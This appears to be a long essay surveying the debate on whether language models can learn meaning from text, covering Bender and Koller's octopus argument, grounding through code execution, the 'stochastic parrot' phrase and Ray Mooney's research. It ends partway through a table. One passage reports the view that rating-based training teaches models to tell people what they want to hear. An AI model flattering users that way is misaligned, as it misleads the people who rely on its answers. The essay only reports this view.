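The 98.8 percent accuracy depended on the training data. When the model was trained only on the pairs themselves, the probe did no better than chance, even though every line was a true equation. Adding lines that set a formula equal to itself raised accuracy to 92.7 percent, and adding each pair in reverse order raised it to 98.8 percent. So a text can contain the necessary information without a model learning it. These models were very small by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

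### Meaning as a place in a network

A different objection is to the first premise, the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a word gets its meaning mostly from the role its concept plays among other concepts. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, uses chess to illustrate a similar view. A bishop is the piece that moves along diagonals, and it does not have to correspond to anything outside the game.

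Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. These all share a connection to paying, letters and delivery. When credit cards came in as a new way to pay, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them. People also understand some expressions that cannot refer to anything, such as "perpetual motion machine".

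If meaning is like this, text is a good place to learn it, because relations between concepts show up as relations between words. Piantadosi and Hill compare the learner to someone who works out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Gravity produced those movements, as human concepts produced the text. They also cite work from 1980 showing that a single stream of measurements can sometimes be used to reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions. They conclude only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from a partial record, and don't claim that this work proves anything about language models.

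Piantadosi and Hill are less convincing when they describe the view they oppose. They say Bender and Koller assume that reference is the key to meaning, but Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent. People can intend to communicate about imaginary things, so perpetual motion machines are no problem for this definition. Piantadosi and Hill do discuss intent separately. They argue that a model's words express its internal states, and they think large models probably do some implicit planning as they write. But that argument concerns the model's own intentions, while the octopus had to work out A's intentions.

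A word's conceptual role also doesn't determine what the word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that looks like Earth, except that what people there call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" played the same role in everybody's thinking but referred to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They agree that the octopus lacks some parts of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but say that he has others. Bender and Koller call whatever the octopus learned "a reflection of" the speakers' intents and the meaning relation. The two sides still disagree partly about whether a reflection of meaning counts as part of meaning.

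### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the Twin Earth thought experiment to argue that a word's reference depends on its history. In another of their examples, ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The tracks are not about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

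Luke knows of Peano only from one false sentence, and he cannot tell Peano from Gödel. He can still refer to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech.

Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces the same false claim. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the second premise, that the model's input is bare form. They argue that the input also has a history of people using it to refer to things, and that this history may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history.

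Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that this contradicts Bender and Koller less directly than it seems to. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn how words relate to what people mean by them, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words are connected to things, as Luke's word is even though he has learned almost nothing.

Their argument also requires the model to belong to the community that uses the word. They think its ordinary-seeming conversation is evidence that it does, but they do not claim to settle the matter. One objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer to Peano. They answer a demanding version of this with the example of Luke, who means to talk about whoever proved the theorem but whose word still refers to Peano. A weaker requirement, that a speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do, is harder to dismiss, and it brings back the question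 of whether a model intends anything.

Even if they are right, this kind of reference is easy to achieve. Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about him. A chatbot's "Canberra" may refer to Canberra for the same reason, but the user still has no assurance that what the chatbot says about the city is true.

### Is there a grounding problem at all?

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the grounding problem comes from a bad theory of meaning, on which words are meaningful because they correspond to things. He prefers the view, associated with the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, that words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them correctly. On this view, "This is a dog" is meaningful because it has a use among English speakers, unlike "tkr br drkg". People who follow these norms leave patterns in their writing, and Gubelmann argues that a model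 can infer the norms from those patterns.

He also extends the octopus story by having O listen to two more islanders, C and D, who have become experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After listening long enough, O could give A excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. This is a good objection to using the bear as a test, because O only needed more text of the same kind.

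It works less well against the third premise. A speaker follows the norm for saying "This is a dog" by saying the words when a dog is there. A transcript records the words but usually not the dog. This leaves open whether a learner could work out the norm from text alone, which is the question Bender and Koller started with. Gubelmann answers that models have succeeded at one language task after another, especially since ChatGPT came out. But ChatGPT had post-training, so its success doesn't clearly show what a model can learn from text alone. It is also a little odd to class Bender and Koller with those who ignore use, since they define meaning by what speakers use expressions to do.

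Lyre accepts the grounding problem but treats grounding as a matter of degree, with three dimensions. *Functional* grounding is having the right internal roles, as with the chess bishop. *Social* grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language. *Causal* grounding is contact with the things themselves. Lyre thinks language models have a reasonable amount of functional grounding, weak social grounding, and only indirect causal grounding, through the people who wrote the text they were trained on. His case depends heavily on studies suggesting that models build internal representations of how the world is arranged.

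To make indirect grounding plausible, Lyre describes Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with unlimited newspapers, books, radio and telephone, but no pictures. It would be strange to say that Papageno's words mean nothing, and Lyre thinks his situation is essentially that of a language model. But the telephone makes a big difference, because Papageno can ask a question, see whether he gets a sensible answer and try again, while a model in pretraining can only predict what other people wrote. He also presumably gets hungry and tired, so some of the words he hears apply to him directly. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, regard meaningful exchanges with caregivers as essential to how people learn their native language. If they are right, Papageno's telephone conversations make him more like a child than like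 GPT-2.

### Code that has to run

Current systems do get something like a telephone in post-training. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a Java function that doubles a number, and the model produces this:

`int twice(int x) { return x * x; }`

The developer's software runs the function on 2 and gets 4, so the function passes. Then it runs the function on 3 and gets 9 instead of 6, so the model earns no reward. Over many such trials, training makes the model more likely to write programs that do what the request describes.

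On Bender and Koller's definition, this should count as grounding. Each run gives evidence about one point of the function they take to be the program's meaning, and that evidence comes from executing the program, not from more text. This also meets their condition for learning from unit tests, because the developer has built the interpretation of the tests into the training.

Some of the English gets grounded too, because the request was in English and the tests stand in for what the person wanted. Bender and Koller said O lacked "a means of hypothesizing and testing" the intents behind the messages. A model that tries out a program and gets a result has a crude version of that, at least for requests to write programs. That method is only as good as the tests. If the developer had checked only the number 2, squaring would have passed for doubling. And however many programs the model runs,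 it gets no direct evidence about coconuts, or about why someone at the door wants to know if it is raining.

Rewards for correct answers in mathematics are a more doubtful case. If the checker only compares the model's final answer with a stored one, "8" with "8", the comparison is much like an assertion in the sense of Merrill and colleagues. It shows that two expressions match without connecting either to anything else. Still, Bender and Koller accept abstract worlds as things outside language, and a reward that depends on getting the number right is evidence about one of them. The model is also in a better position than in pretraining, because it produces its own answers and gets feedback on whether they are right, which makes it more like the learner in the theorem. The checker also separates correct answers from merely common ones, which Michael said text prediction could not do, though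 it can do this only for questions with checkable answers.

Michael came close to this argument in 2020 when discussing what a model could learn by predicting unit tests. Philosophers have since argued about human ratings instead. Gubelmann reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière claimed in 2023 that training on human feedback gives a model the causal and historical connection that reference requires. Gubelmann rejects this because he sees no reason to think that a model contains symbols that need grounding. Lyre says that human feedback gives models "a first kind of social grounding".

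Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that such training makes much difference to what a model can do with meaning. He argues that it adjusts the output but leaves the internal representations largely unchanged, and that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. This is a reason to think the abilities come mostly from pretraining, but his argument concerns tuning for human preferences and may not apply to long training on code that has to run.

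Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends. By that definition, human ratings are a better source of meaning than of truth. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model's training as learning to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". A rating shows that an answer pleased someone, which is good evidence of what that person intended but poor evidence that the answer was true.

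### Definitions and facts

Two people could agree on everything O can do before and after he comes ashore and still disagree about whether he knew part of the meaning of "lavender" while he was underwater. Their disagreement would be about the word "meaning". So would a disagreement about whether conceptual roles are enough without reference, or whether a model can inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. One can also defend Bender and Koller's conclusion by pointing out that, by their definition, a system rewarded for working code is no longer a language model. But that makes their argument less relevant to the products people use.

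In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) accept that people will define understanding differently depending on their purpose. They propose that anyone testing for it should first specify the skill, the task and the kind of data, and then treat the result as evidence only about that combination.

The dispute also involves factual questions about how much of the world's structure a learner can recover from text, how little initial grounding it would need, and whether a given model has the internal structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Ellie Pavlick argues researchers should answer the last question by studying models' representations, not by thought experiment alone. Piantadosi and Hill agree that researchers cannot determine what a model means from its architecture or training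 data. If they are right, Bender and Koller could not establish from the kind of training data alone that a system trained on form cannot learn meaning, but their critics cannot assume that it has learned meaning either.

How far grounding in one area carries over to others is also a factual question. A model that has run thousands of programs has some evidence outside text for what "double" means, but that may or may not help it learn what "coconut" means.

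## What does "stochastic parrot" mean, and what does Bender claim by it?

Bender coined "stochastic parrot" in 2020 for a language model that stitches pieces of language together by probability, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a parrot can say words without knowing what they mean. The phrase first appeared in print in March 2021 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They adopted the octopus paper's conclusion that such models have no access to meaning, but spent most of the paper on other problems.

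### The case against ever larger models

BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. Google's Switch-C, which came out shortly before the paper, had about 4,600 times as many parameters and 47 times as much text. Bender and colleagues thought researchers had pursued this growth without asking whom it would harm. They cite an estimate that one project emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That project included an automated search through many network designs, so it is a poor guide to ordinary training. Training the smaller version of BERT once used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Their argument that the harm is unfairly distributed does not depend on the exact figure. Rising seas threaten people in the Maldives, who were getting no comparable models in their own language,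 Dhivehi.

A bigger collection of text is also harder to inspect, and it is not necessarily more diverse. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the selection further. The developers of another collection threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. That removes pornography, but also some of what LGBTQ people write for one another. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers budget for documentation and collect no more data than they can document.

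Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. This could happen even if the models understood language, since a person who learned about the world only from Reddit would pick up its prejudices too.

The argument about meaning matters more once people read what the models produce. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The software had mistranslated what a person meant, but a chatbot's text has no author who meant anything by it. Bender and colleagues worry that readers will still take it for the words of someone responsible for them. They also cite a study in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message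 board with such posts to make recruits feel surrounded by like-minded people.

Google objected to the paper before publication, and two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs there during the dispute. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on saving energy and reducing bias, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in e-Discovery Team's *Navigating the High Seas of AI*.

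### The passage that defines the phrase

The phrase comes at the end of a passage about why people mistake a model's output for meaningful text. Some of its claims are about the machine and some are about the reader, and different evidence would count against each:

| Claim in the passage | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is not grounded in an intent to communicate | The machine | A good reason to think the model has intentions |
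| It is not grounded in "any model of the world" | The machine | An internal world model that the program uses to produce its text |
| It is not grounded in any model of the reader's mind | The machine | An internal representation of what the user believes or wants, used in the same way |
| The training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" | The data | Training data in which people did this |
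| People are disposed to find meaning and intent in language | The reader | Readers who treat fluent text as mere strings |
| The model is "haphazardly stitching together" forms it has observed | The machine | A better account of how it chooses the next token |
| It does this "without any reference to meaning" | The machine | Evidence that it has learned meaning, in whatever sense is at issue |

The claim about readers has the best support. People make sense of a stranger's note by guessing who wrote it and what that person takes for granted, and they do much the same with synthetic text, as they did with ELIZA. But they do this whether or not there is a mind behind the text, so the habit doesn't show that a model understands nothing, only that a reader's impression of being understood is poor evidence that it does. Bender and colleagues call the meaning that readers find in synthetic text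 an illusion, which follows only if their claims about the machine are also true.

They base those claims on the one about training data. Salvaggio (2026), in a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage for the newsletter *Cybernetic Forests*, points out that this is easy to rebut, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with somebody. Salvaggio replies that the data contain the surface of those exchanges but not the intent behind them, and adds that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". This reply defends the claim by turning it back into the octopus argument, so the same objections apply.

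In a footnote, Bender and colleagues also suggest a test for intent. They don't want to count software that steers a language model towards a particular topic or style as giving it intent. One way to tell the difference, they say, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is an odd test because the result can depend on the organisation alone. If a court made an airline keep its chatbot's promises, that would matter a great deal to passengers, but the chatbot would pass the test without any change to its program.

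The word "haphazardly" is hard to defend, because a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 is not choosing haphazardly. Just before this passage, the paper also presents GPT-3's answers about a Russian mercenary group as coherent and on topic.

Whether a model stitches together sequences it has observed depends on how long the sequences are. The description fits any writer if the sequences are single words, and it is mostly wrong about models if they are long passages. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can take in 2,000 of them at once. The number of possible inputs of that length is 50,000^2,000, which has more than 9,000 digits. Almost any long input will be new to the model, so it can't look up what came next last time. It has to compute the probabilities of the next token in a way that also works for text it has never seen. That doesn't show that the model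 understands the text, but "stitching" leaves out how it computes those probabilities, which is what most needs explaining.

### What other people made of it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to the paper by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to *LLM?*, Tyson's introduction to a podcast interview with Bender, she thinks he totally missed the point. In slides for a talk, Bender (2025) follows the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" with a definition of dehumanization, which includes regarding people as less than human. Besides this moral objection, there is a factual one. People may well predict words when they talk, but someone who asks for bread because they are hungry is also trying to get bread.

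Others use the phrase for much more specific claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven of them. Some people mean that a model only chains words together according to how often they have followed one another. Others mean that it doesn't reason, that it can't update its beliefs, that it has no goals, or that it can't take responsibility for what it says. The essay complains that critics who lose the argument on one claim can switch to another without admitting it. That is a fair complaint about many online arguments, but the essay is less fair to the 2021 paper, because it takes the paper's definition to mean chaining words by frequency. A commenter rightly objects that the paper clearly distinguishes transformers from the older programs that worked from word counts. The paper says that those programs usually looked at five words or fewer,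 while transformers take in far more.

Bender has sometimes made stronger claims. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She had a point if she meant that pretraining does not reward truth as such, though post-training now partly makes up for that. But if her claim was that a model is as unreliable as the toy, it was wrong. A Magic 8 Ball has the same chance of giving each answer whatever the question, while a model's probabilities depend on the question, which is why it can be right about capital cities far more often than chance would allow.

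### What Bender and Mitchell said in 2026

In May 2026 Bender answered her critics in a post on Medium, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She says the phrase is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. She had similarly told a radio programme that the phrase was a way to "make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand, according to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*. The argument for that idea is in the octopus paper, so it can't be refuted or made just by refuting or repeating the phrase.

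She also says the phrase never applied to "AI", partly because she doesn't think "AI" names any one thing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and match photographs of faces. She argues that grouping them under one name makes it look as if a single flexible machine could do all these tasks. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told IEEE Spectrum that she meant only large language models that generate synthetic text, and did not mean the phrase as an insult.

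Mitchell had made a similar point, for a different reason, in a March 2026 post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she says are not stochastic parrots. By that distinction, a chatbot that searches the web and runs programs would not be a stochastic parrot, though it might contain one. Bender is less careful about this in public. The slides for her Harvey Mudd lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), introduce language models as a way to build a chatbot that can reply to anything, and the title is plainly advice about using such products.

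Mitchell also says the phrase was meant to expose a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a program that writes fluently is intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that this is a mistake, but asks for a separate argument that the models lack the internal operations that reasoning requires. That is reasonable, because the models could be intelligent even if their fluency is a bad reason to think so.

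A common objection to the phrase is that parrots repeat what they have heard, while language models write new sentences. Bender replies that "stochastic" already allows for new combinations. In a passage quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong essay, one of the paper's authors likewise explains that the models are not designed to repeat text word for word, but "parrot smaller spans of text" according to what is likely to come next. So novelty alone is not evidence against the description. But the phrase doesn't distinguish a nonsense sentence from a correct new proof, since both are new combinations. If it is compatible with anything a model might write, we can't use it to predict what a model will get wrong. The octopus paper did make such predictions, including the failed one about arithmetic.

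Bender's most important concession in the post is that models that learn from both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in an "extremely thin way". This is consistent with the octopus paper, which counted photographs paired with text as more than form. Even a thin link between words and pictures means that "without any reference to meaning" is no longer quite true of such a model. Many current products take images as input, so she and her critics would now have to discuss how much meaning a model has learned, which the phrase gives them no way to measure.

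### Can a description be wrong?

The passage the phrase comes from includes the statement that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". That looks like a factual claim that researchers could test, which is puzzling if the phrase is only a description.

Salvaggio offers a way to avoid the conflict, which depends on what "grounded" means. Salvaggio says a language model may well contain a model of a world, but it is the language model's own closed world, built from the way people talk. On this reading, even if a program had an accurate internal map of Australia, its sentences about Canberra would not be grounded in Australia, because the map came from other sentences. Salvaggio thinks tools don't change much at the level of meaning either. A chatbot can check whether a train has left the station, but it receives the answer as text.

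The train example is less convincing than it looks, because a passenger who checks the departure board also gets the answer as text. Unlike the chatbot, the passenger knows what a train is from other experience. But the chatbot's answer changes if the train is late, so that answer is connected to something outside its training text.

Even if the phrase is a description, it might be false. Just as an inspector can check the claim that a bridge has no cracks, researchers can look for an internal representation of some part of the world and test whether the model uses it to produce its text. If it does, the passage is wrong about that model, at least as most people would read "any model of the world". According to the LessWrong essay, some models do develop partly coherent representations of this kind.

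The second answer is better. The passage that introduces the phrase makes claims about how the machine works and gives a reason for them. Evidence can count against those claims even if the phrase itself is only a description and, as Bender can fairly say, was never offered as a proof. Salvaggio's reading does make the claim about world models harder to refute, but only by making it much weaker than it seems. The paper's points about cost and undocumented data do not depend on which reading is right.

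Salvaggio has the most trouble with the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's mind. Salvaggio doubts that the model imagines its reader, but points out that an industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader, for instance by training them on human ratings. Like the octopus paper, the 2021 paper defines a language model by text prediction alone, so its definition leaves out that later training. But a chatbot's users see only the combined result of both kinds of training.

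### Bender and Bubeck

In his March 2025 debate with Bender, Sébastien Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", a phrase Bender and colleagues had used about coherence in 2021. Bender means that the reader supplies the meaning, so the program deserves no credit for it. Bubeck meant that the user is the right judge, and he suggested asking whether a chatbot had helped you understand more things rather than whether it understood them itself. That may be the more useful question for a user, but it is a different question, since a good textbook can help people understand things without understanding them itself.

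Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the title "The Great Chatbot Debate" suggests. According to the Computer History Museum, neither thought benchmarks could establish understanding. Bender said a benchmark is always a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it. A viewer in an online discussion of *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) recalled that she illustrated this with a story about Grover, the Muppet, who visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Bubeck also disliked the term "AI" and thought it was "not great" to talk about chatbots as if they were people.

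They disagreed about what evidence to use instead of benchmarks. Bender said that claiming a language model understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody can verify the claim while the training data are hidden. Text that looks like reasoning may only show how closely the system models those data. Bubeck preferred to question the system himself. The same viewer remembered him describing questions that he was pretty sure were not in the training data, and taking the model's success as a sign of understanding. Bender's demand for the data was a direct answer to him, because without the data nobody else can check whether the questions were new.

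Bender and Bubeck would probably have disagreed even with all the data. If Bubeck could prove that a question was new and that the model had answered it correctly, he would have shown that the model can generalise. But Bender defines understanding by the speaker's intent, so she could still say that the model had generalised from form.

Another viewer thought Bender seemed willing to say that home assistants understand. That is a casual recollection, but it fits her definition well. Her Harvey Mudd slides describe older chatbots that matched what people typed to a fixed range of "user intents", and each intent to an action. A device that works this way turns on the lamp when asked, so it understands the request in her sense, although it can do almost nothing else. By Bubeck's test of depth, it would hardly count as understanding. But if the device understands the request, so does a language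 model connected to the lamp, at least for requests about lamps.

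## What does Ray Mooney think language models can and cannot do?

An older home assistant turns on a lamp by using a link between words and actions that a programmer wrote by hand. Ray Mooney spent much of his career trying to get programs to learn such links themselves, because he thought no program could truly understand language without them. In *Learning to Connect Language and Perception*, Mooney (2008) wrote that understanding requires a connection between linguistic concepts and "the world as experienced through perception".

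Mooney was complaining about programs that translated sentences into logical formulas. The symbols in the formulas were arbitrary, so a program could produce a correct formula about dogs even though nothing connected its symbol for "dog" to actual dogs. He cited Harnad's symbol grounding problem, as Bender and Koller did twelve years later. He also thought that most abstract concepts are metaphors built on physical ones, so he gives perception a bigger role than Bender and Koller do.

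### Learning from football commentary

Mooney wanted a program to learn language roughly as a child does, by encountering it while perceiving what people were talking about. Real scenes were too hard for the computer vision of the time, so he and his students began with simulated football between teams of robots. For *Training a Multilingual Sportscaster*, Chen, Kim and Mooney (2010) had people watch four matches and type a commentary. Hand-written rules turned the simulator's record of each match into a list of events, such as `pass(PinkPlayer8, PinkPlayer11)`.

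They then paired each comment with every event from the five seconds before it. "Pink8 passes to Pink11" might be paired with a kick as well as a pass, and the data did not show which one the comment described. The program could not match "passes" to `pass` in the event list by the word itself, because it treated `pass` as an arbitrary label. Each comment had more than two events on average, so over half of the pairings were wrong. About a fifth of the English comments, such as "Purple team is very sloppy today", had no correct event at all.

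The simplest version of the learning procedure starts by treating every pairing as correct and training on all of them. It then uses what it has learned to score each pairing, keeps the best one for each comment and trains again. This can work because the right event keeps appearing with the same words, while the wrong ones vary. The program trained on about 2,000 English comments with a vocabulary of 454 words, and learned to turn comments into events and events into comments. It learned Korean in the same way.

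People then watched clips and rated how accurately the commentary described the match. In English the program and the human commentators both averaged 4.03 out of 5. In Korean the program got 3.41 and the human 4.10, partly because the Korean commentator talked about things missing from the event list. The program sometimes failed to mention goals, which are rare and happen at the same time as other events.

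Near the start of one match, the commentator program announced, "This is the beginning of an exciting match." The remark fit by luck, because the program had wrongly learned to link that sentence with an unrelated event. More than half of the people who rated that clip thought the commentator was human. The clip is a strong example of Bender's point that listeners make sense of a program's output, and it came from a grounded program.

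In 2011 Chen and Mooney, in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, used actions instead of match events. Their program learned by observing people follow written directions through virtual buildings. Mooney's slides for a 2014 talk, *Semantic Parsing*, show several people's directions for the same short route:

- "Take your first left", then keep going until the corridor ends.
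- "Walk to the hat rack. Turn left."
- "Walk forward once. Turn left. Walk forward twice."

(The second version continues with a description of the carpet.) Whichever version a walker read, the correct actions were forward, left, forward, forward. To pass the test, the program had to follow new directions in a building it had not trained on and stop at exactly the right place.

Bender and Koller would count both sets of training data as more than form, because an event on the pitch is close to what the commentator wanted to convey and a walker's route is close to what the person giving directions wanted. But these experiments assume that words need a link to the world, rather than testing whether they do. They show that a program can learn some meaning with such a link, but not how much it could learn without one.

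### One sentence, one vector

Mooney is best known for a remark he made at a 2014 workshop on semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal language that a computer can reason with or execute. One of his early systems answered questions about American geography from a database of about 800 facts. It translated "What is the smallest state by area?" into a formula, which the computer executed by comparing the states' areas and returning the smallest state, Rhode Island.

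A rival approach was becoming popular. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears, so "dog" is near "cat" and far from "computer". Researchers had begun combining the vectors of a sentence's words into one. Mooney told the workshop that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. His slide had masked swear words before "sentence" and "vector", and according to a page at UT Austin, he invited the audience to fill them in with "your language model of informal English".

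He gives his reasons on the same slide. It was unclear how to build the meaning of a sentence out of word vectors, and none of the proposals had the full power of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not" and relations between things. The simplest method is to add the vectors, but that ignores word order. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1) and "bit" is (1, 1). Then "dog bit man" and "man bit dog" both come to (2, 2). By 2014, cleverer methods could tell these sentences apart, but a full account of meaning also has to explain what follows from a sentence like "Every man who owns a dog is afraid of some cat".

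Mooney wanted to use both logic and vectors. He admitted that logic has its own problems, since it is hard to list all the properties and relations a program might need, and meaning often comes in degrees. To decide whether "A man is slicing a pickle" implies "A guy is cutting a cucumber", his group's system translated both sentences into logic, which recorded who was doing what to what. It then used word vectors to add rules such as "a man is probably a guy", giving more weight to rules whose words had closer vectors. Finally, it calculated how probable the second sentence was given the first.

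Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) turned the remark into a research question. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, they designed ten tests of which simple linguistic features a sentence vector captures, and ran them on three kinds of network trained in eight ways. Mooney has also kept the joke going on his home page, *Raymond J. Mooney*, where he gives the remark as a vector of 14 numbers, with a link for anyone who can't decode it.

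The success of the transformer does not refute what Mooney said, because a transformer keeps and uses a separate vector for each token instead of fitting a whole sentence into one. The alternative he recommended has fared worse, because today's language models handle much of what he wanted logic for, even though developers do not give them logical formulas for the sentences they train on.

### What he thinks is wrong with the transformer

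Mooney told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the transformer was conceptually wrong for language, but he did not explain why. His reasons probably include two complaints he made in a spring 2024 podcast interview with Ron Green, *Decoding AI's History and Future with Dr. Raymond Mooney*.

One was that a transformer can take in only a fixed amount of text at a time. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have stressed that a sentence has no maximum length, because a speaker can always add another phrase. A fixed limit therefore struck Mooney as crazy. The other was the amount of computation a transformer needs for long texts. It compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons, and one ten times as long needs about 100 million.

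The first complaint is a weak reason to doubt that a transformer understands anything. People can't follow a million-word sentence either, and Mooney said he was shocked that some models could already take in about a million tokens. The second is about computing costs. Neither has much to do with Bender's argument. A transformer with no length limit and no running costs would still learn from form alone if its only input was text, and Bender and Koller meant their claim to hold for every possible design. Mooney thinks a better design could fix some of the mistakes.

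Mooney gave data as the first reason language models work so well. In the early 1990s he compared symbolic learning methods with neural networks, and found that the choice of method mattered much less than the amount of training data. But he told Green that he did not believe scale was all you need. He thought companies had already collected nearly all the public text on the internet and that transformers were "sort of plateauing". He said he hated to make such predictions because he had also predicted a plateau shortly before transformers came along.

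This prediction has not held up either, as language models have improved greatly since 2024. Mooney hoped for progress from new designs such as Mamba, which reads text in order and needs computation that grows only in proportion to the text's length. He also expected a lot from models that combine language with images, sound, video and the actions of robots. This reflects his long-standing interest in grounding, which he presented in the interview as a promising direction for research. He did not say that models without it could understand nothing.

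### Thermostats and people

Mooney told Green that he sees intelligence as a continuum, while people tend to think of it as something you either have or don't. He cited John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who held that even a thermostat is intelligent to some extent because it senses the temperature and acts on it. Mooney called the thermostat "epsilon intelligent", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. He put language models much higher and wondered how anyone could deny that they were intelligent at some reasonable level.

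For a couple of years, Mooney had been telling audiences that language models are sometimes surprisingly smart and sometimes surprisingly stupid. The stupid mistakes made him think that the models' statistical patterns did not capture the deep understanding that people have of a text or a subject. He also said that these limitations were becoming less prominent.

The thermostat example is somewhat hard to reconcile with Mooney's work on grounding. A thermostat senses temperature and acts on it but has no language, while GPT-3 had a great deal of language and no perception. A single scale from thermostats to people can't show that difference, so a text-only model could move far up the scale without getting any closer to what he called true understanding in 2008.

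Mooney may use "intelligence" for what a system can do and keep "understanding" for something more demanding. He may instead now think perception matters less than he once did, but the first reading fits the interview better, since he says there that the models are intelligent but lack people's deep understanding of a text.

### Why did Maggie leave the cup?

Mooney also has his own evidence about how well models understand stories. He has been interested in the subject since his doctoral work in the 1980s, and illustrates it with an example from Roger Schank, an early researcher in the field. John goes into a restaurant, orders a steak, leaves a tip and goes. The story never mentions eating, but readers know that John ate the steak. To work this out, programs at the time needed a hand-written "script" of what happens in restaurants. Mooney's thesis program learned a script for kidnapping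 from one detailed story by working out how each action helped somebody achieve a goal.

Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021) built *TellMeWhy*, a large test of this kind of gap-filling. They used templates to turn sentences from 9,636 very short stories into 30,519 questions, so that "Cam ordered a pizza" became "Why did Cam order a pizza?", and collected three people's answers to each. For about 29 percent of the questions, most of the people who answered could not find the answer in the story. The story about Cam, for example, gives no reason for his order, and one person answered that he was hungry.

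Three raters used five-point scales to judge whether each answer to a smaller set of 464 questions was grammatical and valid. They accepted about 95 percent of people's answers as valid. The models did far worse. One of the best, a version of Google's T5, had mostly learned to copy from the story, which supplied nearly every word in 59 percent of its answers, compared with 35 percent of people's. Lal and colleagues concluded that progress would require new systems able to reason about actions, plans and goals.

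Much of the progress came within about a year, from larger models. *Using Commonsense Knowledge to Answer Why-Questions* (Lal, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), which Mooney also co-wrote, scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree that the answer is valid) to +2 (strongly agree). The best model of 2021 had averaged 0.36 on that scale. A T5 with 11 billion parameters averaged 1.21, and GPT-3, which had no training on these questions, averaged 1.17. When the researchers added a sentence of common-sense knowledge from another program to each story, GPT-3's average rose to 1.32, compared with 1.35 for people.

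Mooney described this result to Green from memory. The best model matched people on average, he said, but it got more top scores than people did and also a number of ones and twos on a five-point scale, which people never got. The published ratings mostly bear him out:

| Rating | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 52% | 44% |
| +1 | 37% | 55% |
| 0 | 8% | 0% |
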